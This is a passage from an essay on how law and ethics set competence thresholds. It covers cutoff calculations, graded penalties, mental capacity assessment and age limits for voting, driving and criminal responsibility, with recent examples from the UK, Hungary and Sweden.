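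The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so making both mistakes ten times worse doesn't change it. If *E* were zero, the threshold would be 1, and the pool could hire only someone who was certain to be competent. People can easily underestimate *E* because drownings make the news and rejections of good lifeguards don't.

The rule assumes that we can compare how bad the two mistakes are, which is difficult when one is a risk of death and the other is a loss of freedom. It is still useful in such cases, because anyone who insists on 90 per cent confidence is treating one mistake as nine times as bad as the other, and we can ask whether they believe that.

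### When competence comes in degrees

The rule so far treats each candidate as either competent or not. If competence comes in degrees, we can instead ask how much good or harm admitting someone at each level would do.

Suppose driving ability runs from 0 to 1, and call a person's level *c*. A licence is worth 40 to anyone who gets one, and a driver at level *c* is expected to cause 100(1 − *c*) of harm to other people. The net value of licensing that driver is 40 − 100(1 − *c*), which equals 100(*c* − 0.6). This is positive above 0.6 and negative below it, so the threshold should be 0.6.

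The threshold of 0.6 for drivers is pragmatic because it depends on how much harm drivers do at each level of ability, not on any special change at 0.6. If better roads and cars halved that harm at every level, the threshold should be 0.2, even though nobody's ability had changed.

We can also calculate how much a misplaced line matters. Suppose candidates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the legislature puts the line at 0.65 instead of 0.6. It then wrongly excludes 5 per cent of candidates. The net value of licensing them ranges from 0 to 5 and averages 2.5, so the mistake reduces net value by 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125 per candidate. A line at 0.7 wrongly excludes 10 per cent of candidates, with an average value of 5, and reduces net value by 0.5 per candidate. Lines that are too low by the same amounts reduce it equally. A perfectly placed line produces a net value of 8 per candidate, so an error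 of 0.05 loses less than 2 per cent of the benefit.

This helps explain how a threshold can be good even if its exact position is arbitrary. A small error near the best position affects only people whose admission makes little difference overall. But the calculation depends on how candidates are distributed. If half of them were between 0.6 and 0.65, the loss from putting the threshold at 0.65 would be ten times as large.

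The small loss to society can also include a large loss to one person. A woman at 0.64 should have a licence, but a line at 0.65 denies her one. She loses 40, other people avoid an expected harm of 36, and the net loss is only 4. A legislature that looks only at the total will see little reason to care about her. If she can't get to work without a car, she has a good claim to a second test or some help with transport.

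### Proxies and individual tests

Competence is hard to measure directly, so legislatures often use a proxy, an easily checked feature such as age. A proxy will misclassify some people whom a test would classify correctly, but this doesn't mean we should test everybody.

Suppose an age rule misclassifies 15 per cent of people, an individual test misclassifies 5 per cent, and each error costs $200. Errors then cost an average of $30 per person under the age rule and $10 under the test, so the test is worth using if it costs less than $20 per person. If it costs $25, we should keep the age rule, even though the test makes only a third as many mistakes.

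Testing people has drawbacks beyond the examiner's fee. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) treats these as a reason to accept a fixed age of consent, because measuring young people's maturity would be extremely impractical and invasive even if we knew how to do it.

Another option is to test only the people for whom the proxy is least informative. Suppose that all the errors the test would correct are among the 40 per cent of people closest to the line. Testing only them saves the same amount with 40 per cent as many tests, so each test is worth up to 50. Doctors similarly presume that patients can make their own decisions, and investigate only if they have a reason for doubt.

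Tests also give more power to the people who run them. Kolber compares a speed limit of sixty with a ban on driving at an unsafe speed. The limit catches someone doing sixty-five on a clear, empty road and allows someone to do fifty-nine on a crowded, icy one. The ban avoids both mistakes in principle, but police officers have to decide what is unsafe, and they may be biased. An average error rate does not reveal such bias. If most of a test's errors fell on one ethnic group, a less accurate age rule might be fairer, since everybody has to wait the same number of years.

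### Smooth and bumpy laws

How much the placement of a threshold matters depends on what happens to people on either side of it. Kolber calls the relationship between two quantities smooth if a gradual change in one produces a gradual change in the other, as with a dimmer switch and the brightness of a room. It is bumpy if a gradual change sometimes has no effect and sometimes has a dramatic one, as with an ordinary light switch.

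A flat $100 fine for speeding is bumpy, while a fine of $10 for each mile per hour above the limit is much smoother. Suppose the limit ought to be 62 but the legislature sets it at 60. Under the flat fine, a driver going 61 pays $100 when she should pay nothing. Under the graded fine, she pays $10, and nobody overpays by more than $20.

Bumpy criminal laws can do far more damage. Some American states increase the sentence for selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school, by as much as ten years in Arkansas, but a seller one foot further away gets no increase. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a man offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine. He faced a minimum sentence of thirty years if this counted as "using" a firearm in a drug crime, and the Supreme Court held that it did. Kolber doubts that the ordinary meaning of "using" could settle such a case, and regrets that the Court did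 not explicitly consider how much the sentence depended on its interpretation.

Kolber's main argument for smoother criminal law is that the leading theories of punishment support it. If punishment should match culpability, a slightly more culpable offender deserves slightly more punishment. If punishment should prevent crime, a slightly more dangerous offender usually warrants a slightly longer sentence. A law that forces judges to choose between widely spaced penalties rounds sentences up or down, and offenders whose sentences are rounded up may spend years in prison as a result.

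A sharp threshold can be replaced with a sliding scale in practice. Many American courts used to award nothing to accident victims whose own carelessness had contributed even a little to their injuries. Most now reduce the award in proportion to the victim's share of the fault. A cyclist who was 10 per cent at fault for injuries worth $50,000 would once have received nothing, but would receive $45,000 under a purely proportional rule.

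Kolber acknowledges several drawbacks to grading penalties by culpability. Deciding how culpable someone was takes more work than deciding whether they crossed a line. People may have less warning of what penalty to expect, and judges with more discretion may be more biased. Some jumps in punishment are also very hard to remove, since the difference between no nights in prison and one is much greater than that between 999 nights and 1,000.

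Eisenberg (2021), in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, accepts that smoother punishment would be better but thinks the obstacles may be insurmountable. One obstacle is the gap in severity between prison and other punishments. Rhode Island lets some offenders serve their sentences at home with electronic monitoring, for twice as long as they would have spent in prison. Every eligible offender since 1989 has taken the offer. This suggests that they find a day in prison worse than two days at home, and that doubling the time does not close the gap.

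Stigma is another obstacle. A court can adjust a prison sentence by a month, but a person either has a criminal record or doesn't. In the United States, someone convicted of possessing drugs and someone convicted of a violent assault may receive sentences in proportion to what they did, but face the same longer-lasting restrictions on jobs, housing and public benefits because both crimes are felonies.

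Adding intermediate categories can also introduce new biases if the standard for placing people in them is unfair. Eisenberg's example is provocation, a partial excuse that placed a killing between justified killing and murder if the killer's loss of control was judged understandable. It traditionally helped a man who killed on discovering his wife's adultery, but generally not a woman who killed a violent husband after years of abuse, because she was more likely to have waited and planned.

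More generally, Segev argues that even if morality is mostly a matter of degree, it doesn't follow that the law usually should be, because the effects of smoother laws depend on many facts that nobody has established. Segev thinks the law is as likely to be too smooth overall as too bumpy. That seems reasonable for the law as a whole, but we can still judge particular reforms. Kolber, for example, suggests giving defendants one day's credit against a prison sentence for every ten days they spent confined at home before trial. It is hard to see why ten months of confinement should count for nothing, and the credit would cost little and require no extra discretion.

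### Should the standard rise with the risk?

We can't make every consequence a matter of degree, since a surgeon either operates or doesn't. Another option is to vary the threshold with the stakes.

The law of England and Wales calls competence to make a decision "mental capacity". Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, people are unable to make a decision if they can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, in *Risk and Capacity*, point out that at least three of these four abilities come in degrees, but that the Act recognises nothing between having capacity and lacking it. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, writes that how well a patient understands her situation is a factual question, but whether she understands it well enough for her decision to stand is a normative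 one.

In *Deciding for Others*, Buchanan and Brock (1986) argue that the threshold for competence should depend partly on the harm or benefit expected from following the patient's choice. They think a test of competence has to balance the patient's well-being against her right to decide for herself. On their view, as outlined in Stanford University's *Capacity and the competent patient*, accepting any patient who can express a preference would leave some unprotected, and requiring patients to make the choice of a reasonable person would give too little weight to self-determination. Buchanan and Brock look instead at how the patient reasons, and require better reasoning when the likely harm is greater.

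To adapt the driving example, suppose that a patient values making her own decision at 40, and that the expected harm from a bad decision is 100(1 − *c*), where *c* is now her ability to decide. She should make the decision if *c* is above 0.6. If a bad decision would do four times as much harm, the threshold rises to 0.9.

But this assumes that making her own decision is still worth only 40, and often it will be worth more. A wrong decision about having a leg amputated is dangerous, but most people would also hate someone else to make that decision for them. If the value of deciding also rises fourfold, to 160, the threshold returns to 0.6. The standard should therefore rise only when the possible harm grows faster than the importance of deciding for oneself. Shipsides and colleagues quote an advocate of the approach whose slogan, "the greater the risk, the stricter the standard", omits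 this condition.

Shipsides and colleagues also distinguish three things that might increase with risk: the ability we require, the evidence we require of that ability, and the effort we put into the assessment. The amputation example concerns ability, while the lifeguard rule concerns evidence, since it determines how confident the manager must be that the applicant is competent.

The case for more effort is the strongest of the three. If the loss from each error is 2,000 instead of 200, a test that cuts the error rate from 15 per cent to 5 per cent is worth up to 200 per person instead of 20. This is true even if both kinds of error have become ten times worse and the threshold has stayed the same. A hospital can therefore have good reason to call in a specialist for a life-or-death decision without demanding more of the patient.

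English law has moved in roughly this direction. In 1992 the judge Lord Donaldson said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required". The Law Commission, whose proposals led to the 2005 Act, came to doubt this. It thought that some decisions require patients to understand more information, but that a broad understanding of it should always be enough. It did favour requiring stronger evidence when the consequences were more serious. In 2008, however, the House of Lords ruled in a case about taking children into care that the standard of proof was the balance of probabilities, however serious the consequences.

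Shipsides and colleagues conclude that the Act does not require greater ability or more evidence as risk increases. The Act can still take account of risk, partly because riskier decisions may involve more information and assessors can take more care over them.

The balance of probabilities amounts to a threshold of 0.5. If the threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is, 0.5 is right only when the two are equally bad, and often they won't be. Perhaps the best defence of a fixed standard is that assessors who could adjust it might do so to overrule choices they disliked.

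### Competent to accept but not to refuse?

Suppose doctors recommend a safe treatment for a dangerous condition, so that refusing it is much riskier than accepting it. If the standard for competence rises with the risk of what the patient chooses, she might be competent to accept the treatment but not to refuse it. Buchanan and Brock acknowledge this result. The philosopher Mark Wicclair objects that it makes little sense, because a patient has to compare the same two options whichever she chooses. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, classify decisions by the information a person has to understand and appreciate to make them. On that approach, accepting and refusing the same treatment seem to be the same kind of decision.

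Den Hartogh agrees with Wicclair about this but thinks a standard can still rise with risk. We assess a patient's competence to find out whether she has the authority to decide, and someone with that authority can decide either way. If she isn't competent to refuse, she isn't competent to accept, and her doctors need consent from someone who represents her. But choosing between a safe treatment and probable death is riskier than choosing between two safe treatments, so it may require more ability whichever option she prefers.

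This reply seems to succeed, and it explains why the asymmetry looks natural in practice. Doctors presume that patients are competent and rarely investigate one who agrees with them. If a patient refuses and then fails an assessment, her agreement would have been invalid too. But nobody would have checked it, so she appears to have lost only the power to refuse.

Den Hartogh accepts that where the right decision is clear, a refusal is evidence of incompetence, just as a wrong answer is evidence that someone can't do a calculation. But in medicine, the doctor and the patient may disagree about what the right decision is. The legal scholar Elyn Saks asks who is to define harm. A patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds may think that accepting it would harm her far more than dying. If doctors count only medical harm, the standard will be highest for patients whose values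 differ from their doctors'.

Den Hartogh concludes that we should stop presenting these judgements as findings about ability. When we decide whether to overrule a patient, we consider how harmful her choice is, how much it matters by her own values, how seriously overruling her would infringe her autonomy, and how able she is to decide. Calling the result "incompetence" hides the first three considerations. This is convincing, because a doctor who says "you are not competent" makes a claim about the patient that is hard to dispute, while one who says "this is too dangerous for us to leave to you" has to defend that judgement. But openly weighing harm against autonomy could lead doctors to overrule patients whose abilities nobody doubts. Den Hartogh accepts that the distinction between protecting incompetent people and overruling competent ones would become less sharp. Many people will see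 that as a reason to keep a threshold.

### The disability-rights objection

All of this assumes that people may lose the right to decide if their abilities are poor enough. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects that assumption in its General Comment No. 1 (2014), on the right to equal recognition before the law. The committee distinguishes mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions, from legal capacity, the standing to hold and exercise rights. It agrees that mental capacity varies from person to person, but holds that a lack of it, real or supposed, must never justify taking away someone's legal capacity.

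One of the committee's reasons is that tests of mental capacity discriminate against disabled people. The Mental Capacity Act seems open to this charge, because it applies only to people whose inability to decide results from "an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain". If two men both fail to weigh the risks of refusing an operation, one because of a brain injury and the other because he is stubborn, only the man with the injury can lose the right to decide.

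A legislature could answer this objection by applying the same test to everyone, whatever the cause of their difficulty. That would not satisfy the committee, which also objects that assessors claim to know the inner workings of people's minds and then deny a basic right to anyone who fails. Den Hartogh, who defends some interference, gives the example of a woman with dementia whom others stop from cooking her own meals or spending her own money. She will feel that they no longer recognise her as an equal, and although they may be able to justify stopping her, they cannot justify it to her.

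The committee wants states to replace decisions made on people's behalf with support for making their own. If others can't establish what someone wants even after considerable effort, they should follow the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences, not their own view of the person's best interests.

Critics reply that support is sometimes impossible. For example, a man delirious from a severe infection pulls out his drip and says he is going home. He has always wanted to live, and there is no time to help him think it through. If the staff do as he says, he may die because of confusion that would have passed in two days. If they treat him because it is what he would really want, they override what he is saying now. The obvious reason for doing so is that he can't currently understand his situation, which is a judgment about his mental capacity, whatever the staff call it.

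This objection seems decisive against abolishing such assessments altogether. Shipsides and colleagues leave the dispute aside because laws based on capacity will probably remain in many countries for the foreseeable future. But the case of the delirious man does not justify taking away someone's right to make any of her own decisions for years. Nor does it show that others should decide by their own idea of her interests, since the staff can defend treating him on the basis that they are following his values.

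The committee is also right that ability depends partly on the help people get. In the medical example, a patient at 0.5 is below a line of 0.6, but a clear explanation and an unhurried conversation might bring her up to 0.7. The Law Commission's draft bill made some allowance for this, since it would not have counted people as unable to understand information if they could understand an explanation of it in broad terms and simple language. An assessor who skips the explanation may wrongly record that a person lacks capacity.

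## What do age limits for voting, driving and criminal liability show?

Legislatures use age to decide when a child may vote or drive, and hardly anyone assesses the child's abilities first. One country may have a dozen different age limits. Many of these limits have origins other than the abilities an activity requires, so their variety alone does not show that people become agents by degrees, and sooner for some purposes than for others.

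### Sharp lines at different ages

American law has no general category for adolescents. Scott (2000) explains in *The Legal Construction of Adolescence* that the law usually treats a teenager as either a child or an adult, with a single birthday separating the two. But the age depends on the legal purpose, so people become adults in a series of abrupt steps. Ryan (2020), in *The Law of Emerging Adults*, adds some steps that come after eighteen.

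| What changes | Age in the United States |
|---|---|
| A court can try someone as an adult for murder | 10 or younger in 27 states (1990s) |
| Driving licence | 16 in most states |
| Voting and binding contracts | 18 |
| Alcohol, and a credit card without a co-signer | 21 |
| Election to the House of Representatives | 25 |
| End of cover under a parent's health insurance | 26 |
| Election as president | 35 |

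The ages follow this order partly because some activities require more maturity than others. Being president, for example, takes more maturity than driving a car. Scott also thinks the gap between the driving and drinking ages is useful, because it gives young people some independence while protecting them and others from their poor judgement about alcohol.

Other age limits have little to do with maturity. In many states, teenagers can consent to treatment for drug abuse or a sexually transmitted disease, but need a parent's consent for most other treatment. Legislatures made the exception because teenagers might avoid treatment if their parents had to know about it.

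Some age limits also have historical causes. The age of majority in common law was twenty-one, apparently because most men in the Middle Ages could carry armour by then. In 1971 the Twenty-Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gave eighteen-year-olds the vote. The Senate committee that recommended it said eighteen-year-olds were mentally and emotionally capable of taking part in democracy. It also pointed out that criminal courts already treated them as adults and that the government was drafting them to fight in Vietnam. Scott thinks the war explains much of the timing, which seems right, since eighteen-year-olds had not suddenly become more capable.

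States then lowered the age of majority for many other purposes. As a result, many courts ruled that divorced parents could stop supporting their children at eighteen, although some were still at school. The reasons for letting eighteen-year-olds vote have no bearing on who should pay for their education, and some states later extended the duty of support.

In 1970 the magazine *National Review* complained that every argument for a voting age of eighteen applied just as well to seventeen. This is a fair complaint about the exact age, but it would apply to any other age too. Ability seems to set a rough range for each limit, and politics, convenience and habit do much to determine where in that range it falls.

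Two proposals from 2018 show why a country might still want several age limits. After a nineteen-year-old carried out a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, some people who admired the surviving students' campaign for gun control wanted to lower the voting age to sixteen, while many others wanted to raise the age for buying guns to twenty-one. The proposals are compatible if voting and being trusted with a gun require different abilities that mature at different times.

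### Reasoning matures before self-restraint

The best-known evidence that different mental capacities mature at different ages comes from Icenogle and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*. They tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. Cognitive capacity, which includes memory and logical reasoning, reached adult levels at around sixteen. Psychosocial maturity, which includes controlling impulses, thinking about the future and resisting peer pressure, did so only after eighteen. Icenogle and colleagues call this difference a "maturity gap" and conclude that it is reasonable to set one age for matters that depend mainly on reasoning and a later one for those in which restraint is important.

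The result agrees with an earlier study of more than 900 people in the same age range. According to *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*, reasoning in that study matured by sixteen and restraint only in the twenties. The psychologist Laurence Steinberg worked on both studies, so the later one is not a fully independent check. But it extends the finding well beyond the United States, where much of the earlier research took place.

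Icenogle and colleagues compared people of different ages at one time instead of following the same people as they grew up, so some of the differences between teenagers and thirty-year-olds could come from having grown up in different decades. Their results are also averages, which don't show how well age predicts a particular person's maturity.

A smaller study, *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index*, followed 141 children through three rounds of tests between the ages of 11 and 18. The tests covered self-control, risky decisions and the processing of emotions. A child's results could be used to estimate their age to within about ten months, and the correlation between estimated and actual age was 0.71. The two therefore shared only about half of their variation (0.71 squared is about 0.5), which makes age a useful but rough proxy for these abilities.

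Physical development accounts for some of the variation, but it affects different abilities in different ways. In the same study, boys in advanced puberty had weaker self-control and took more risks than others their age. But *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* found that, among adolescents of the same age, those with more mature skeletons had better working memory and processed information faster. The gap between reasoning and restraint may be particularly wide for some early developers.

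Teenagers' brains are still developing, as campaigners often say, but this doesn't support any particular age limit. The review *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* describes scans of 103 people aged 5 to 32 that show the brain maturing into adulthood, and reports that some mental abilities keep improving into people's thirties. If an unfinished brain were enough to excuse someone, hardly anybody under thirty would be fully responsible. Age limits should depend on whether people have enough of the abilities that a particular activity requires.

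The maturity gap could justify letting sixteen-year-olds vote while holding them less responsible than adults for many crimes. A voter can take weeks to decide, ask for advice, and mark her ballot in private. A boy whose friends dare him to join a robbery may have only a few seconds to decide while they watch. He might be as good as an adult at making unhurried, private decisions but much worse at making quick ones in front of his friends.

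### Should sixteen-year-olds vote?

In *What Should the Voting Age Be?* (2020), Nelkin starts from a presumption that every citizen of a democracy should be allowed to vote, because voting lets people protect their interests and be recognised as equals who can govern themselves. Anyone who wants to exclude sixteen-year-olds therefore has to give a reason, and the usual one is that they lack some necessary ability.

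The philosopher Nicholas Munn argues that it is inconsistent to hold fourteen-year-olds criminally liable but deny them the vote. Australia holds people criminally liable at fourteen, and from the age of ten if the prosecution shows that they knew they were doing wrong. An American court, deciding which people with severe mental impairments could vote, required only that they understand the nature and effect of voting well enough to make a choice. Munn thinks that if fourteen-year-olds can understand that a crime is wrong, they can also meet this standard, because it is no harder.

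Nelkin thinks this comparison considers only the ability to recognise reasons. She argues that voting, like responsibility, also requires the ability to act on them. Suppose a girl can work out which candidate she thinks best, but always votes for whoever her friends like. Her vote doesn't express her own judgement, so it does little to help her govern herself.

Requiring voters to have self-control strengthens the objection to voting at sixteen, because sixteen-year-olds tend to lack it. Nelkin replies that they need only as much self-control as voting requires. Peer pressure is strongest between about fourteen and eighteen, but it affects some kinds of decision much more than others, and a secret ballot makes it easy to ignore. Voters also have time to think. Steinberg and his colleagues concluded that by sixteen, adolescents are probably as capable of mature decisions as adults when they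 can deliberate calmly and get advice.

This argument is convincing about how people behave in the polling booth, but less so about how they form their opinions, which can take months of angry debate among friends. But adults form political opinions in much the same way, and Nelkin needs to show only that sixteen-year-olds are not much worse at it. Some evidence suggests that sixteen-year-olds know and care less about politics than older people do. Supporters of a lower voting age reply that people take more interest once they can vote, and cite Austria, which lowered its voting age to sixteen in 2007.

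Nelkin accepts that age is an imperfect proxy for the abilities that voting requires. She is not very worried about sixteen-year-olds who can vote but lack these abilities, because many adults lack them too. Excluding a capable fifteen-year-old is harder to justify, because it does seem unjust. Nelkin still defends the age limit because she thinks a test would be worse. People would disagree about what it should measure, and it could exclude those who had a poor education, perhaps for life, whereas the fifteen-year-old has to wait only a year. If this defence is not enough, she suggests, the law could let younger people show that they are competent, although that would also require a test.

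The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe objects to treating age as a proxy for ability. He is writing about criminal liability, but the objection also applies to voting. If age matters only because it predicts ability, we should replace it whenever something else predicts ability better. But most people would reject a rule that held girls liable at sixteen and boys at eighteen, even if girls matured earlier and the rule made fewer mistakes. They would also reject adding race to the rule, even if that made it more accurate. Yaffe concludes that we must have some other reason for using age.

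Nelkin's reply, which seems a good one, is that accuracy is not the only thing that matters in a proxy. A rule that used race would give the impression that race itself affects people's standing, and that impression would do great harm even if the statistics were right.

### Why governments are lowering the voting age

In the United Kingdom, a bill to let sixteen-year-olds vote in all elections passed the House of Commons in September 2026. The British Overseas Voters Forum's *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in the Lords on 24 November. Sixteen-year-olds can already vote in elections to the Scottish Parliament and the Welsh Senedd. Stanford's *The Government's Electoral Reform Proposals* (2026) dates the change to 2015 in Scotland and 2021 in Wales.

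In the UK Government's *Votes at 16* (2026), ministers argue that today's decisions will affect young people for the rest of their lives, and that voting from a young age will make them more likely to take part in elections later. They say little about young people's ability. The first argument applies even more strongly to six-year-olds, so it can't explain why the voting age should be sixteen.

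The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026) cites research from Austria, Scotland and Germany, where people who could first vote at sixteen or seventeen were more likely to keep voting into their twenties than people who had to wait until eighteen. The society, which campaigns for lowering the voting age to sixteen, suggests that this is because most sixteen-year-olds live at home and are still in education, while many eighteen-year-olds have just moved away and find it harder to register. If this is right, eighteen is an awkward age for a first vote even though eighteen-year-olds are more mature, and the reason for preferring sixteen is where people live rather than how well they reason.

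Opponents have proposed Lords amendments to the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). One would set the voting age at seventeen instead of sixteen, to find out why the government chose sixteen. Another would keep it at eighteen, so that people could vote in parliamentary elections only once they were old enough to stand in them. Stanford notes that arguments about the voting age have generally focused on what else people can legally do at that age. These comparisons prove little by themselves, because the reasons for stopping a boy from buying whisky are not reasons to stop him from voting.

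Some critics suspect that governments lower the voting age to help their own party. Llewelyn (2026) reports in *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age* that the government was accused in the Lords of "gerrymandering the franchise", or changing the electorate to its own advantage. The same suspicion could arise in Hungary, where the prime minister, Péter Magyar, said in July that he would support a voting age of sixteen because most people under eighteen are now well enough informed. Népszava's *Tizenhat évre csökkentené a választójogi korhatárt Magyar Péter* (2026) observes that young people had won the April election for his party. Even if a government lowers the voting age to help its party, that doesn't show the new age is wrong. Magyar could be right that most people under eighteen are well enough informed, whoever they vote for.

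### Criminal liability and the death penalty

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled that no state may execute anyone for a crime committed before the age of eighteen. The rule is categorical, so it protects every such offender regardless of maturity. It limits only the penalty, so a court can still convict a seventeen-year-old of murder and impose a long prison sentence.

The majority thought that people under eighteen are less culpable because they are less mature and more reckless, more vulnerable to pressure from others, and less fixed in character. The Court admitted that these differences do not disappear at eighteen, and that some people under eighteen are more mature than some adults will ever be. But it thought that a line had to be drawn, and that society drew it at eighteen for many other purposes.

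Christopher Simmons, the defendant, fits the general description badly because he planned his crime rather than deciding in a few seconds under pressure. At seventeen, he discussed the plan with friends and told them they could get away with it because they were minors. He then broke into a woman's house with one of them, tied her up and threw her off a bridge. In dissent, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected that some seventeen-year-old murderers are mature enough to deserve the same penalty as adults, and that juries can consider a defendant's youth case by case.

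The majority replied that the brutality of a crime might make jurors ignore the defendant's youth. It added that even expert psychologists find it hard to tell a young person whose crime reflects passing immaturity from the rare one who is beyond reform. This is the best defence of the rule. If the threshold should depend on how bad each mistake would be, an irreversible penalty calls for near certainty about culpability, which individual assessment of teenagers can't provide. This doesn't show that Simmons himself was less culpable than an adult. The defence also applies only to the death penalty, since a court can shorten a prison sentence that later proves too harsh.

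Justice Antonin Scalia raised a different objection, that the American Psychological Association had contradicted itself. It told the Court in *Roper* that people under eighteen were too immature to face execution, but it had argued in an earlier case that they were mature enough to decide about abortion without their parents. Steinberg and his colleagues answered with the distinction between calm and heated decisions. A girl considering an abortion can usually take time and consult a doctor, whereas many teenage crimes are impulsive. The two positions are therefore compatible, though this answer is weakest for a carefully planned crime like Simmons's.

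Scott accepts sharp age lines for most purposes but thinks they work badly in criminal justice. She argues that the law should treat adolescents as a distinct group, which would allow a court to hold a boy of sixteen responsible for a robbery and still punish him less than a man of thirty. Reformers in the early twentieth century described young offenders as innocent children, and later politicians described them as hardened adults, but she considers both descriptions largely fictions.

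Sweden has recently moved the other way. Its age of criminal responsibility was fifteen, and gangs were recruiting younger children to carry out violent crimes. According to Daily Maverick's *Sweden drops plan to lower age of criminal responsibility to 13* (2026), more than fifty children under fifteen appeared in court in one year on suspicion of murder or attempted murder. The government proposed lowering the age to thirteen for the most serious crimes, although its commissioner had recommended fourteen. CTV News' *Swedish parliament cuts age of criminal responsibility to 14* reports that most of the 126 groups the government consulted, including the police and the prison service, opposed thirteen. The government dropped the proposal in June because it lacked support in parliament.

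On 13 August 2026 parliament chose fourteen instead, by 281 votes to 66 (Thairath Online, *Sweden Lowers Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility to 14*, 2026). The law came into force on 10 September, three days before a general election. It is temporary and covers only particularly serious crimes, according to Erikshjälpen, a children's charity that opposes the change (*14-year-olds can now be sentenced to prison in Sweden*, 2026).

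The abilities of fourteen-year-olds might justify the second of these limits. Seeing that murder is wrong takes less moral understanding than seeing what is wrong with a complicated fraud, so people could become responsible for murder at a younger age. But these abilities can't explain why the law is temporary, because fourteen-year-olds will be no less mature when it expires. The government was responding to gangs, and whether the law works depends on how the gangs respond. If gangs use children because the courts can't imprison them, the new limit gives gangs a reason to recruit thirteen-year-olds.

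Human Rights Watch's *Sweden Drops Plan to Jail 13-Year-Olds. It Should Stop There* (2026) also opposed an age limit of fourteen, partly because the brain develops rapidly in adolescence. That is a reason to treat fourteen-year-olds differently from adults, but it also applies to fifteen-year-olds, whom Sweden already held responsible. The organisation's more relevant argument is that prosecuting younger children doesn't make communities safer and draws those children into the criminal justice system when they most need other kinds of help. If so, the new limit fails by the government's own standard.

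In *The Age of Culpability* (2018), Yaffe argues that young offenders are owed leniency because they have less say over the law than adults do. If he is right, sixteen-year-olds who gain the vote lose much of their claim to lighter punishment. But the argument from the maturity gap implies that they can have both the vote and leniency, because voting depends on reasoning and the leniency is justified by weaker self-restraint. This second view seems more plausible, since a boy who steals because his friends urged him to seems no more to blame in a country where he can vote than in one where he can't.

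### Driving in stages

Most age limits grant a permission all at once, but many American states phase in driving through graduated licensing. A new driver under eighteen first gets a learner's permit, then a provisional licence with restrictions, and finally a full licence. In 2000, for example, according to Scott, minors could not drive without an approved adult after midnight in California or after nine in the evening in North Carolina, and in South Carolina they could drive alone only in daylight.

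Such a scheme lets teenagers practise where mistakes are less likely to kill anyone. It also fits the developmental evidence, because teenagers' self-restraint is weakest in settings like a car full of friends late at night.

The effect of graduated licensing on crashes is not entirely clear. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, analysed fatal crashes across the United States from 1986 to 2007. Where states restricted both night driving and passengers, the rate of fatal crashes was 26 per cent lower among sixteen-year-old drivers than where neither restriction applied, but 12 per cent higher among eighteen-year-olds. There was no clear difference across all drivers aged sixteen to nineteen.

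The restrictions may therefore have delayed some fatal crashes instead of preventing them. One possible explanation is that eighteen-year-olds who grew up with restrictions had less practice at driving in difficult conditions. Another is that some teenagers waited until eighteen to get a licence, because the restrictions generally ended at that age, and then started driving at any hour with no experience.

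If the second explanation is right, the problem is that the gradual scheme still has a sharp cutoff at eighteen. A state could remove it by requiring all new drivers to complete the same stages, whatever their age. This would burden a thirty-year-old woman who needs to drive to a night shift, but she is a beginner too. Age is a poor proxy for experience, which a licensing office can record directly.

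### Does age matter only as a proxy?

Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, questions an assumption behind most of these arguments, that age matters only because it correlates with ability. He calls this the Standard View. It explains why adults may overrule a five-year-old for her own good, but he thinks it fails for adolescents of about fourteen to eighteen.

Most adolescents meet any standard low enough for ordinary adults to meet, so a standard that excludes adolescents will also exclude many adults. For instance, we could require a settled sense of who one is, or the ability to criticise conventional morality from an impartial point of view, but psychologists find that many adults have neither. Adults are not always more careful either. Franklin-Hall cites a study suggesting that adolescents are more averse to risk than young adults.

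Yet we restrict adolescents in ways we would never restrict adults of similar ability. We don't let them live on their own, and we press them to stay in education, often to improve them and not just to protect them. Franklin-Hall calls the resulting conflict the Dilemma of Liberal Education. Liberals want to respect the choices of anyone competent to make them, but also want to give young people far more than the minimum competence they need for independence.

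His solution is that stage of life matters in its own right. Autonomy includes being the author of one's life as a whole, and interference at the start of a life is much less intrusive than interference in the middle. Suppose that Leo, who is sixteen, and Martin, who is forty-five, are equally sensible, and both want to give up studying mathematics. Making Leo continue for two years keeps several careers open to him and disrupts few of his plans, whereas making Martin continue would interrupt a life he has been building for decades. We can treat them differently without claiming that Leo is less competent.

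This explanation of compulsory schooling is attractive, but it depends on Leo having a long life ahead of him. If he were terminally ill and unlikely to reach eighteen, two more years of mathematics would take up most of the life he had left, and would be hard to justify as a way of helping him become the author of that life. The justification may therefore depend on how much of a person's life is still to come, and age is again only a proxy for that.

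Stage of life also matters in some rules about older people. The philosopher John Harris's "fair innings" theory would give younger patients priority for scarce treatment because older ones have already lived longer. Jotwell's 2025 review of Nina Kohn's *Ageless Law* discusses this theory alongside rules that use age as an easy-to-use but often poor proxy for frailty or need. Someone could reject every rule that uses age as a proxy and still accept Harris's theory, because it is not a claim about older patients' abilities.

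Franklin-Hall's argument covers only restrictions that benefit the young person, so it doesn't explain age limits that mainly protect others. For example, we stop twelve-year-olds from driving because they might kill someone. Nelkin points out that the argument also gives no obvious support to a higher voting age, since being unable to vote at sixteen doesn't help anyone run her own life later.

### Age limits as evidence for gradualism

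The law grants adult status in steps, but this adds very little to the evidence that moral agency comes in degrees. We would probably have much the same steps even if everyone gained full moral agency at seven. Eight-year-olds would still be too small to drive and would know too little to vote, and parents would still want a say in their education. The main evidence for degrees of agency comes from studies of what children and teenagers can do.

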